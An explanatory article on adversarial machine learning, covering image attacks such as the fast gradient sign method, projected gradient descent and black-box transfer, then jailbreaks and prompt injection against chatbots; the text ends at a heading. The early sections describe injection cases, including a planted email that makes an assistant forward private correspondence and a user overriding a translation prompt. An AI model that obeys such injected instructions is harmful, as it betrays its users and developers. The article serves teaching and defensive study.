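# How adversarial attacks moved from pixels to prompts, and what skill they now need

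## What are adversarial attacks and jailbreaks?

An adversarial attack is an input designed to make a machine-learning model fail. The best-known attacks of the 2010s changed a photograph's pixels too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make an image-recognition program name the wrong object. Since late 2022, many attacks have instead been ordinary sentences that someone types to a chatbot to make it produce text its developer trained it to withhold. This kind of attack is usually called a jailbreak.

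Pixel attacks and jailbreaks both belong to adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that exploit how models learn from data, and of defences against them. They target a model after training, when it is in use. The field also covers poisoning, which corrupts the data a model learns from, and privacy attacks, which extract information about that data or the model.

### Classifiers and language models

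A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. Given a picture of a handwritten digit, it returns one of ten labels, usually with a confidence score for each. Developers train it on correctly labeled examples rather than writing the sorting rules by hand. Training adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers, often millions of them) to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the model's answers are from the correct ones. An attacker can later do the reverse, keeping the parameters fixed and changing the input to increase the loss.

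A language model predicts text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for any run of tokens it gives a probability to each token that might come next. To write an answer, the program picks a next token, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product, which Jin, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakZoo*, a survey of jailbreaks and defences, use to state the attacker's problem. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y* of *m* tokens:

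p(*y* | *x*) = p(*y*₁ | *x*) × p(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × p(*y*ₘ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₘ₋₁)

The prompt appears in every factor, so changing it can change the probability of every token in the answer. In these terms, a jailbreak is a prompt that makes a forbidden answer likely.

The prompt is all the text that the model receives before it answers. In a commercial chatbot, it normally opens with a system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions about the model's role, tone and limits. The application then adds the user's message and perhaps some documents or web pages, and the model receives everything as one sequence of tokens. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces many security holes in language-model applications to this arrangement. Because instructions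 and data share a channel, an attacker who controls some of the data can insert instructions into it.

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests. It comes after a long first stage in which the model learns to predict text from the internet and picks up abilities that its developer may not want it to use. Developers commonly begin safety training by training the model further on examples of good answers. Then people rate or compare the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and developers train the language model to produce text that the second model scores highly. The resulting model usually declines to explain how to build a bomb. But the refusal is a learned tendency, and the knowledge may well still be there. Vassilev and colleagues describe attackers as trying to "recover or re-enable" capabilities that this training had curbed.

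### Adversarial example, jailbreak, prompt injection

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that a model gets it wrong, usually while a person would still get it right. The change is called a perturbation. The term "adversarial example" comes from work on images, but Vassilev and colleagues' glossary defines it broadly enough for any model, since it includes "misbehavior" as well as a wrong label.

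A jailbreak is a prompt or prompting technique that gets a model past its safeguards. The word comes from ordinary software, where it meant taking a system apart to find flaws and using them to gain privileges the maker had withheld, as Jin and colleagues explain. In their language-model example, a model refuses a plain question about making a bomb but may answer in detail when a jailbreak prompt is added.

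Prompt injection means placing instructions in text that a model processes, so that it follows them instead of those from its developer or user. *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025), a series of blog posts by the programmer who popularised the term, gives the example of a translation app. The developer writes a one-sentence prompt telling the model to translate whatever follows into French, and the app adds the user's text to the end. If the user tells the model to ignore the earlier instruction and write a Spanish poem about pirates, it may do so. That is harmless, but the same technique can do harm when an assistant has access to someone's email. A stranger could send a message telling the assistant to forward private correspondence, and when the owner asks for a summary of the inbox, the assistant may forward it.

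Vassilev and colleagues call the pirate poem a direct injection, because the attacker is the user, and the email an indirect one, because the attacker is a third party and the user is often the victim. An injection can also happen without an attacker. Willison describes a tool that answered questions by searching his software's documentation. When someone asked it about the meaning of life, it began talking like a gerbil. The search had returned release notes containing a sample prompt that asked a model to play a witty gerbil, and the model had followed it.

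People in the field disagree about whether jailbreaking is a kind of prompt injection. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of software risks, defines jailbreaking in *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* as prompt injection that makes a model disregard its safety protocols entirely. Willison treats the two as separate. He says an injection requires a developer's trusted text to be joined to somebody else's untrusted text, as in the older attack called SQL injection, where a website pastes a visitor's words into a database command. By that definition, someone who sends a harmful request to a model with no system prompt may jailbreak it without injecting anything. In *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, Schulhoff (2024) writes that he too considered jailbreaking a subset of prompt injection until an exchange on the social network X changed his mind.

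The glossary of Vassilev and colleagues defines a jailbreak by its purpose, getting around restrictions on what a model may output, and a prompt injection by its mechanism, exploiting the way trusted and untrusted text are joined. Keeping purpose and mechanism separate clears up much of the confusion between the terms, since one input can be both. For example, if a developer has written the safety rules into the system prompt, an injection that overrides the system prompt is also a jailbreak.

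The distinction matters in practice because, as Willison points out, a filter trained on known jailbreaks may catch a disguised request for a napalm recipe but miss a polite instruction to email the latest sales figures to an outsider, which contains nothing that looks harmful. Rankings can also blur the distinction. OWASP's August 2026 list put prompt injection first for the third year running, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), but under the foundation's 2025 definition that entry also includes jailbreaks.

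### Goal, access and permitted change

Two attacks are hard to compare without knowing what each attacker wanted, what each could see of the model, and what each was allowed to do to the input.

Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers' goals by what the attack damages, which can be a system's availability, the privacy of its data, or its integrity, meaning that it produces the answers its owner intended. Most attacks on image classifiers damage integrity. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs a particular one, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign. For models that generate text or images, the taxonomy adds another goal, "misuse enablement", which means getting round the limits that an owner has put on a system's use. Jailbreaks belong in this category. Unlike a classifier that mislabels a stop sign, a jailbroken chatbot may give a clear and correct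 explanation, but one that its developer had decided nobody should get.

Attacks differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's internal numbers and can compute the gradient, which measures how the model's error changes as each part of the input changes. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. Few outsiders have white-box access to a company's model, and Vassilev and colleagues say that researchers study the white-box case mainly to test a system against the worst adversary it could face. In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses knowledge of the defence in place to design the attack.

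Black-box attackers can fool image classifiers in several ways. If the system returns confidence scores, they can estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and measuring how the scores change. If it returns only a label, they can search along the boundary between two classes, which typically takes recent methods under 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. They can also train a substitute model, attack it with full access, and try the result on the real target. The attack often works there too, which is called transfer.

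Attackers can have the same range of access to chatbots, but the typical attacker has only black-box access and can just send prompts and read the replies. Some services also let customers adjust how randomly the model picks its tokens, or report token probabilities, which gives an attacker more control or information. Developers of open-weight models publish the models' internal numbers so that anyone can run and alter them. This gives attackers full white-box access, and an attack built on an open-weight model may transfer to a closed one.

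The permitted change is where images and chatbots differ most. Research on image classifiers usually starts from a correctly classified picture *x* and asks for a perturbation δ that changes the label while staying under some limit ε:

find δ such that f(*x* + δ) ≠ f(*x*) and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here f is the classifier and ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation, which researchers measure in several ways. L0 counts how many pixels changed, L2 is the straight-line distance between the original and perturbed images, and L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value. On the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, an L∞ limit of 8 allows every pixel value to change by up to 8.

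The limit keeps the attack hidden and also determines the correct label. If the new picture is almost identical to one that everybody agrees is a panda, then it is a panda too, and any other label is a mistake. Nobody has to judge the output. Without a limit, the attacker could swap in a photograph of a bus, and the label "bus" wouldn't show that the model had made a mistake.

Criminals did not follow this rule. Vassilev and colleagues report that the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face verification in the second half of 2020, by people wearing masks or presenting deepfakes or pictures of somebody else. They also cite a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages (fake sites that steal passwords). Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers identified 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by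 cropping, masking or blurring images, without optimisation. The research literature mostly covered mathematical attacks rather than crude ones like these, partly because small perturbations are much easier to define and score.

Attacks on chatbots have no comparable limit, because there is no original text to stay close to. The attacker can rephrase the request, translate it, bury it in pages of other material or spread it over a long conversation, as long as the text fits in the model's context window. These changes must preserve the attacker's purpose, since the attack fails if the model answers a different question.

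Without the limit, there is also no ready-made right answer. A chatbot fails, for these purposes, when its response breaks a policy, and a judge, which may be a person, a written rule or another model, has to decide whether it did. Policies differ between developers, so the same paragraph can be a failure for one company's chatbot and acceptable from another's. It can also be unclear what a policy covers. Willison gives the example of a user who asks how to kill all of the Apache processes on a server, a routine question about web software that could easily trip a filter for violence. Judges may also disagree about whether an attack worked when the response agrees to help but then contains nothing useful. The attack success rate, the share of attempts or of harmful requests for which an attack is judged to have worked, is therefore better defined for image classifiers than for chatbots, where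 it depends on the policy and the judge as well as the model.

### From spam filters to ChatGPT

The first targets were spam filters. In January 2004 John Graham-Cumming showed that one learning spam filter could work out which words to add to a message to get it past another, and the same year Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues analysed how spammers could evade simple classifiers. Vassilev and colleagues trace the theory back to work by Michael Kearns and Ming Li in 1988. Many researchers hoped that more complex models would hold up better, but in 2013 two groups, led by Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy, independently used gradients to fool them. Szegedy's group, which worked on deep neural networks for images, coined the term "adversarial examples". In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues cut the calculation to a single step with the fast gradient sign method, and image attacks became a large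 research field. Language models brought a different kind of attacker. Willison wrote about prompt injection in September 2022, after the prompt engineer Riley Goodside had posted examples on Twitter. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30 that year, and within days its users were trading prompts that got it to say what it had learned to refuse. Many of these prompts did little more than ask it to play a part.

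## How does changing pixels fool an image classifier?

A computer stores a grey photograph as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel, and a colour photograph as a list with three numbers per pixel. An attacker can therefore treat making an adversarial example as a mathematical problem of finding small changes to those numbers that will change the classifier's label.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, posed the problem in this form. They took an image *x*, chose a wrong label *l*, and looked for the smallest perturbation *r* that would make the classifier f give that label:

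minimise ‖*r*‖₂ subject to f(*x* + *r*) = *l* and every value of *x* + *r* lying between 0 and 1

The last condition keeps each pixel between black (0) and white (1), so that the result is still a picture. This problem is hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so they solved an easier version, minimising *c*‖*r*‖ + loss(*x* + *r*, *l*). The first term penalises large changes, and the second shrinks as the network gets closer to classifying the image as *l*. They tried different values of *c* to find a small perturbation that still made the network output *l*. They did the minimising with L-BFGS, an algorithm that uses gradients to improve its guess over many rounds.

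Szegedy and colleagues changed pixels to fool every network they studied, on every image they tried. One network was AlexNet, which sorts photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 classes. They altered photographs that AlexNet had recognised correctly so that it labelled all of them "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065, less than two steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. They had to magnify the changes tenfold to show them in print.

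Random noise does far less damage than perturbations computed to fool a particular network. On MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits almost unreadable to people, but accuracy only fell to 51%. Computed perturbations of about 0.06 brought the targeted network's accuracy to zero.

### The fast gradient sign method

L-BFGS was too slow to make adversarial examples in bulk. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) replaced the search with a single formula that takes only a few lines to derive.

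Write J(θ, *x*, *y*) for the loss, where θ stands for the model's parameters, *x* for the image and *y* for its correct label. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, written ∇ₓJ, has one entry for each pixel value. If the entry for pixel *i* is *g*ᵢ, then changing that pixel by a small amount ηᵢ changes the loss by roughly *g*ᵢηᵢ. Over all *n* pixels:

J(θ, *x* + η, *y*) ≈ J(θ, *x*, *y*) + *g*₁η₁ + *g*₂η₂ + … + *g*ₙηₙ

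The attacker wants to make the loss as large as possible without moving any pixel by more than ε. Since each pixel has its own term in the sum, the attacker can deal with them one at a time: where *g*ᵢ is positive, raise the pixel by the full ε, and where it is negative, lower it by ε. Only the sign of each entry matters, which gives the fast gradient sign method:

*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, *x*, *y*))

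Here *x*′ is the adversarial image, and "sign" turns each entry of the gradient into +1, −1 or 0, according to its sign. The attacker needs to compute the gradient only once, using backpropagation, which is also used to train the network. The derivation assumes that the loss is nearly linear near *x*. This is only approximately true of neural networks, but for logistic regression, a simpler classifier, the method gives exactly the most damaging perturbation within the limit.

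A logistic regression with four inputs is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose that it decides whether a picture shows a cat, that its weights are (2, −1, 3, −2), and that the input is (0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3). It multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results to get a score:

2(0.5) − 1(0.2) + 3(0.1) − 2(0.3) = 0.5

The formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns this into a probability of 0.62, so the answer is "cat". If that is correct, the loss rises when the score falls, and each entry of the gradient has the opposite sign to its weight. The attacker therefore moves the inputs with positive weights down and those with negative weights up. With ε = 0.1, the new input is (0.4, 0.3, 0, 0.4):

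2(0.4) − 1(0.3) + 3(0) − 2(0.4) = −0.3

The probability of "cat" is now 0.43, so the label flips. No input moved by more than 0.1, but the score fell by 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 3 + 2) = 0.8 because all four changes lowered it. Of the 16 ways to move each of the four inputs up or down by 0.1, only two flip the label, which helps explain why random noise is a poor attack.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes:

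| Model | Images | ε | Share misclassified | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s and 7s only | 0.25 | 99% | not given |
| Softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

A softmax classifier is logistic regression extended to more than two classes, and maxout is a kind of neural network. Without an attack, the logistic regression misclassified 1.6% of its images, and a maxout network misclassified about 1% of the digits. Under attack, the networks also assigned high confidence to their wrong answers, so discarding low-confidence predictions would not have caught the attack.

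An ε of 0.25 is a large change, a quarter of the distance from black to white. Goodfellow and colleagues defend it by arguing that nearly every MNIST pixel is either ink or blank paper, so people can still read the altered digits easily. On a full-size photograph, a much smaller ε of 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can store, was enough to change the label given by GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier. They show this for one photograph and don't give a success rate.

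### Attacks that take many steps

A gradient is reliable only near the point where the attacker computed it, so one large step can miss. Projected gradient descent takes many small ones, and computes a new gradient each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write each step as:

*x*ᵗ⁺¹ = Π(*x*ᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, *x*ᵗ, *y*)))

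The step size α is smaller than ε. The projection Π moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the permitted range. The attacker usually starts from a random point within that range and can repeat the process from other starting points in case the first attempt fails.

Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but with very similar losses. They took this as evidence that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, though they acknowledged that there could be a few perturbations with much higher losses that such attacks would not find.

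Against an undefended network, the extra steps may hardly matter. The one-step method alone cut the accuracy of one of their MNIST networks from 99.2% to 6.4%. The extra steps matter more against networks trained to resist attacks. One of their CIFAR-10 networks trained this way kept 56.1% accuracy against one step but 45.8% against twenty. Networks they trained only on one-step adversarial examples with a large ε had no resistance to projected gradient descent. Testing only with the one-step method can therefore make a network look more robust than it is, as *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes. Projected gradient descent has become the standard benchmark attack, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

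Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, went back to looking for the smallest perturbation that works, and asked what exactly the attacker should minimise. Their attack minimises ‖δ‖ + *c* · f(*x* + δ), where δ is the perturbation and f is now a measure of how far the attack still has to go:

f(*x*′) = max(highest score of any other class − score of the target class, 0)

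The scores are the network's raw outputs, before it converts them into probabilities. Once the target class has the highest score, f is zero, and the attack only has to reduce the size of the perturbation. Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates for f. The worst was cross-entropy, the loss that earlier work had mostly used, which needed about three times as much distortion as the best. They attributed this to its gradient, which is tiny near the original image and grows enormously on the way to the adversarial one, so no single value of *c* works for the whole search.

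They tested the attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the target network had classified correctly. When any wrong label would do, the one-step method, its iterative version and their own attack all succeeded every time. When the attacker had to produce a particular label, picked at random, the one-step method succeeded on 2% of attempts, the iterative version on 99% and their own attack on 100%. Their attack could also force any label they wanted by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value. None of the attacks took more than a few minutes per image.

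### Attacking a model from outside

All of these methods need white-box access, which outsiders seldom have. An attacker without it can try transfer, which means computing a perturbation on one network and using it against another. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks on each. Perturbations computed for a network from one half fooled a network from the other half only 5.9% of the time, compared with 2.4% for random noise of similar size. When they enlarged the perturbations to a standard deviation of 0.1, the rate rose to 43%, while the rate for noise of that size stayed below 3%.

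Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, turned this into a method for attacking a model over the internet, when all it returns is a label. In one experiment they began by drawing 100 digits on a laptop trackpad and sending them to the target to be labelled. They trained a substitute network on the answers. Then they used the substitute's own gradients to alter each image in the direction where its output was changing fastest, and sent the altered images to the target for labels as well. Each round doubled the collection, and after six rounds they had 6,400 labelled images. (Choosing the new images at random did not work.)

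The substitute classified only 67% of MNIST digits correctly, but it had learned roughly where the target's decision boundaries lay, well enough to be used to fool it. Papernot and colleagues applied the fast gradient sign method to the substitute with ε = 0.3, and the target, a network hosted by the company MetaMind, misclassified 78.72% of the resulting images. Starting from 150 MNIST images instead of the trackpad drawings raised this to 84.24%. With simpler substitutes, they achieved misclassification rates of 96.19% against a model hosted by Amazon and 88.94% against one hosted by Google. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that the Amazon result took 800 queries.

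However, the researchers attacked classifiers they had trained themselves using each company's service, rather than the companies' own products. They did so without examining the classifiers' internals, as an outsider would have to. The perturbations were also large, at nearly a third of the brightness range.

An attacker who can't query the target can compute images that fool several substitute networks at once. In a 2016 experiment (reproduced in Goodfellow's *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, 2018), Liu and colleagues built images to fool four ImageNet networks together, then showed them to a fifth that they hadn't used. The fifth network classified between 0% and 6% of the images correctly, depending on which network they held out.

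An attacker can also do without a substitute by querying the target repeatedly. This can work even if the target returns only labels, but the simplest version uses its reported confidence. In the four-input example, an attacker who doesn't know the weights can raise the first input by 0.01 and see the probability of "cat" rise from 0.622 to 0.627. That reveals the sign of the first weight, and three more queries reveal the signs of the others. A colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 inputs, so testing them one by one would be slow and conspicuous, and much of the research tried to reduce the number of queries. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) attacked Google Cloud Vision, an image-recognition service that Google had trained on its own data and a more realistic target than a digit classifier set up for the experiment.

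### What an attacker needed

To carry out one of these attacks from scratch, an attacker needed the target's gradients, a substitute model, or enough queries to do without either. They also needed computing time, code to run the optimisation, and enough calculus to decide what to optimise and work out why a run had stalled. Computing time was cheap by 2016. The mathematics was a bigger obstacle, since even specialists had been using a poor loss function until Carlini and Wagner compared the alternatives.

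But only the first person to build an attack has to do the mathematics. Carlini and Wagner put their code online, and they took the implementation of one older attack in their comparison from CleverHans, an open-source library of standard attacks. In the lecture *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*, Goodfellow (2016) introduced the library to students at Berkeley and listed "Attacking is easy" among his conclusions. Anyone who could run a machine-learning program could now use the fast gradient sign method without deriving it, though they still needed a model whose gradients they could compute.

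Some attacks on physical objects were as crude as they look, but the best-known one took skill to design. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and got a classifier to read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. This worked in every image they took in the laboratory and in 84.8% of the video frames they filmed from a moving car. The skill lay in working out where the stickers should go. The researchers had full access to the classifier, which they had built themselves, and they optimised the pattern over many views of the sign at different distances, angles and light levels. They also confined the pattern to patches that would pass for graffiti and penalised colours that a printer could not reproduce.

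Technicians at the security company McAfee stuck a strip of tape across the middle of the "3" on a 35 mph sign, according to Beene (2020) in *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1*. CBS News' *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape* reported that two 2016 Teslas read the sign as 85 and their cruise control sped up. The trick failed on newer versions of the cars, according to ITPro's *McAfee researchers trick Tesla autopilot with a strip of tape*, so it exposed a weakness in one camera system rather than in cars generally.

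*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) provides the best evidence that an attacker could do without gradients. The researchers only rotated pictures by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about a tenth of their width or height. Using only queries, an attacker who tried ten random combinations of rotation and shift on each photograph and kept the worst cut an ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 76% to 48%. Trying all 775 combinations on a grid, again using only queries, cut it to 31%.

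Using gradients to find the best angle and shift did worse than the ten random guesses, leaving accuracy at 63%. The loss has many small peaks as the angle and shift vary, so an attacker who follows the gradient uphill tends to get stuck on a low one. Adding random rotations and shifts to the classifier's training raised accuracy against the grid attack by less than two percentage points, so the problem was not just that it had seen too few tilted pictures. A 30-degree tilt is obvious, so these pictures would break the usual limit on pixel changes, but people can still tell what is in them.

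By 2018 Goodfellow no longer required an adversarial example to involve a small perturbation. His examples included a phone photo he had taken of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision model tagged only as "material". He called the contest over small perturbations a "toy game", useful for basic research because it is clear and difficult, but irrelevant to most practical security.

Tilting a picture or putting an apple in a bag can cause a mistake, but the attacker can't choose which mistake. Once image models had learned to read, attackers could use handwriting to choose it. In 2021 OpenAI described "typographic attacks" on CLIP, a model it had trained on images and text together, and said that they required "no more technology than pen and paper". In an example shown by The Decoder, CLIP classified an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note on it as an iPod.

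## Why do such small changes work?

A handwritten "iPod" misleads a model because the model has learned to read, but a shift of 0.007 in each pixel is harder to explain, because it changes nothing a person would use to tell objects apart. Researchers first guessed that the cause was overfitting. Deep networks have so many parameters that training might bend their decision boundaries (the surfaces that separate one class from the next) tightly around the training images, leaving pockets of wrong answers in between.

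In *Adversarial Examples*, a 2021 lecture at Berkeley, Levine explains that if overfitting were the cause, networks that had overfitted in different ways would have different adversarial examples, and simple models with few parameters would have hardly any. But attacks often transfer between networks, and logistic regression fails too. Averaging doesn't help much either. Goodfellow and colleagues combined twelve maxout networks trained from different random starts, which should have cancelled out the quirks of each one. An attack on the whole group still caused an error rate of 91.1% on MNIST digits, and an attack designed against a single member caused 87.9%.

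### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed nearly the opposite explanation, which is that networks are too linear. A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of the pixels, written *w*·*x*. If an attacker adds a perturbation η, the score becomes:

*w*·(*x* + η) = *w*·*x* + *w*·η

As in the fast gradient sign method, the attacker does best by moving every pixel the full ε in the helpful direction, so η = ε · sign(*w*). With *n* pixels and an average absolute weight of *m*, the total shift is:

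*w*·η = ε*mn*

In the four-input cat classifier, that was 0.1 × 2 × 4 = 0.8. If a linear classifier for colour photographs had 268,203 inputs and an average weight of only 0.01, an ε of 0.007 would shift its score by 18.8. That is enough to lower the probability of the correct answer from 99.99% to less than 0.01%. The total shift grows with the number of inputs, even though the limit on each pixel stays the same.

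Designers keep deep networks close to linear because that makes them easier to train. Many networks use rectified linear units, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. A network of these units is made of linear pieces, like a surface covered in small flat tiles. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that models which are easy to optimise are also easy to perturb.

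"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested how linear a network's response was by moving a picture of a 4 along the direction given by the fast gradient sign method and plotting a maxout network's ten class scores against ε, the size of the step. The scores followed nearly straight lines, and the network kept giving wrong answers over a wide range of ε. If this is typical, an attacker only has to move the input far enough in roughly the right direction, rather than find a small region where the network fails. It would also help explain transfer, since a direction that is roughly right for one network may be roughly right for another.

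Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether linearity explains transfer by showing images made to fool a maxout network to two other models. One was a softmax classifier, which is linear apart from its final conversion of scores into probabilities. The other was a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds only to inputs near particular points and is much less linear. When the maxout network and the softmax classifier were both wrong, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. For the maxout and RBF networks, the figure was 54.3%. The difference fits the linear explanation, but 54.3% is still a lot of agreement for ten classes, and Goodfellow and colleagues accept that linearity does not account for every shared mistake.

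Adversarial digits fooled the RBF network 55.4% of the time, but its average confidence was 1.2% on those mistakes and 60.6% on clean digits. When the researchers tried deeper networks with similar units, any version non-linear enough to resist attack had a high error rate even on its training data.

### Towards the average of another class

Another explanation is that a perturbation points towards the centroid, or average, of another class. To turn a 3 into a 7, the attacker would in effect add a faint copy of the average 7 and subtract a faint copy of the average 3.

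The published sourcing for this claim is thin. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, trace it to a remark Ian Goodfellow made about 72 minutes into a 2017 lecture at Stanford. Mouton (2024), in the doctoral thesis *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, cites the same remark and adds in a footnote, "Perhaps we need not take this single remark too seriously."

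The slides for Goodfellow's 2016 Berkeley lecture offer some indirect support. They show three perturbations with an L2 size of 3.96. One changes the picture's actual class, a random one leaves the class unchanged, and another turns the picture into rubbish. According to the slide, experiments typically use a size of 7, which is equivalent to changing every pixel of a 28-by-28 digit by 0.25. So the distance between classes can be smaller than the perturbations researchers allow.

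The better support is a proof. Hess, Duivesteijn and Mocanu (2020), in *Softmax-based Classification is k-means Clustering*, show that a network ending in a softmax layer always picks the class whose reference point is nearest. (In k-means clustering, a standard way to group data, each item likewise joins the group with the nearest centre.) The proof is short. Let *f* be the list of numbers, or features, that the network's second-to-last layer produces from an image, and let *w*ₖ be the last layer's weights for class *k*. The network picks the class with the highest score *f*·*w*ₖ. Adding the same vector *v* to every *w*ₖ raises all the scores by the same amount, so the winner doesn't change. Now choose *v* so that the new vectors *z*ₖ = *w*ₖ + *v* all have the same length. The squared distance from the features to each of them is:

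‖*f* − *z*ₖ‖² = ‖*f*‖² − 2*f*·*z*ₖ + ‖*z*ₖ‖²

Only the middle term differs between classes, so the class with the highest score also has the nearest *z*ₖ. For *c* classes, the theorem requires the second-to-last layer to have at least *c* − 1 numbers, which is enough to find a suitable *v*.

The points *z*ₖ, which Hess and colleagues call centroids, come from the network's weights and lie in the space of features rather than pixels. They are not averages of images or of anything else. Some may have negative coordinates, which the features of many networks never have, so there may be no image whose features lie near them. The proof therefore supports a modest version of the centroid explanation, in which a successful attack moves an image's features closer to another class's point than to its own class's point.

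Hess and colleagues also derive a minimum size for any perturbation that changes the label. This minimum can be tiny if the reference points are close together, if the image's features land far from their own point, or if the earlier layers stretch small differences between images into large ones. When they retrained networks to keep each image's features near the average for its class, the number of CIFAR-10 images they could make the networks misclassify by changing one pixel fell by a factor of 2.7 to 6.8.

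*The Odds are Odd* (2019) reports measurements that fit this explanation. Adversarial perturbations moved the features unusually far along the difference between two classes' last-layer weights, which is also the direction from one reference point to the other. The label can't change without some movement in that direction, so the evidence is how far the features moved.

### An example with 10,000 pixels

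In a simple enough case, the linear and centroid explanations are the same. Suppose there are two classes of picture, and every picture has 10,000 pixels. Each pixel's average brightness differs by 0.1 between the classes, and each pixel has independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

Guessing the class from a single pixel would be right only 52% of the time. But across all 10,000 pixels, the distance between the two centroids is 0.1 × √10,000 = 10, or ten standard deviations of the noise. The best boundary is a flat surface halfway between them, perpendicular to the line that joins them, so each centroid is five standard deviations from it. The classifier is wrong only when noise carries a picture across this boundary, which happens about 3 times in 10 million.

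Moving every pixel by 0.05 towards the other class's average moves the picture a total distance of 0.05 × √10,000 = 5. This takes an average picture exactly to the boundary, and slightly more would change its label. Each pixel changes by a twentieth of the noise already in it. The linear formula gives the same answer. If every weight is 0.1, the average picture's score is 50 above the threshold, and the change lowers it by ε*mn* = 0.05 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 50.

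If the attacker instead moves each pixel up or down by 0.05 at random, the changes mostly cancel. The picture typically moves only about 0.05 towards or away from the boundary, which is 100 times less. This also suggests why training on random noise is a poor defence. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on digits with random changes of ±0.25 per pixel, and it still misclassified 86.2% of the digits altered by their attack.

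The example also corrects an impression that the formula can give, that extra pixels make an attack easier. Here is the same calculation for smaller pictures:

| Pixels | Distance between centroids | Ordinary errors | Change per pixel that reaches the boundary | How much less a random change does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 31% | 0.05 | 10 times |
| 2,500 | 5 | 0.6% | 0.05 | 50 times |
| 10,000 | 10 | 3 in 10 million | 0.05 | 100 times |

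The attacker needs to change each pixel by 0.05 however many pixels the picture has, because the average picture's lead over the threshold grows as fast as ε*mn* does. Extra pixels make the classifier more accurate. It can become nearly perfect by adding up thousands of clues that are each too weak to see, and the attacker can then change all those clues at once.

### Where the two explanations part

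Unlike independent noise, real photographs vary a great deal in some ways, such as overall brightness, and very little in others. A good classifier gives more weight to clues with little noise, and this tilts the boundary so it is no longer perpendicular to the line between the centroids.

Two features are enough to show the effect. Suppose the class averages differ by 4 in feature A, which has noise of 2, and by 0.4 in feature B, which has noise of 0.2, so the two features are equally informative. The best linear classifier weights each feature by its difference divided by the square of its noise, which gives 1 for A and 10 for B. An attacker who moves a picture from one class average straight toward the other, mainly along A, has to move it 2.01 to reach the boundary. The shortest path follows the weights, mainly along B, and is only 0.40 long.

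Mouton's measurements suggest that real networks are more like this than like the 10,000-pixel example. Mouton computed the smallest perturbations for 10,000 images on each of twelve networks trained on small colour photographs, then split each perturbation into principal components, directions ordered by how much the training images vary along them. The top components, which held 70% of the variance, made up less than about 1% of the perturbation. The lowest components, which together held 1% of the variance, generally made up 40% to 80%. Mouton takes this as evidence against the centroid explanation, because one would expect the line to another class's centroid to follow a direction of high variance. That expectation seems likely to be right, but it isn't a measured result.

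A hint of this had already appeared in the 2014 experiment on 3s and 7s. Goodfellow and colleagues remark that a person would not readily connect the best perturbation for their logistic regression with the difference between a 3 and a 7. A faint average 7 would be much easier to recognise. *Meet You Halfway* (2022) makes the related objection that moving towards nearby examples of the target class may work for elementary problems but not for natural images, which are usually very far apart.

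So the centroid explanation holds up fairly well for a network's features and badly for its pixels.

### Are networks really that linear?

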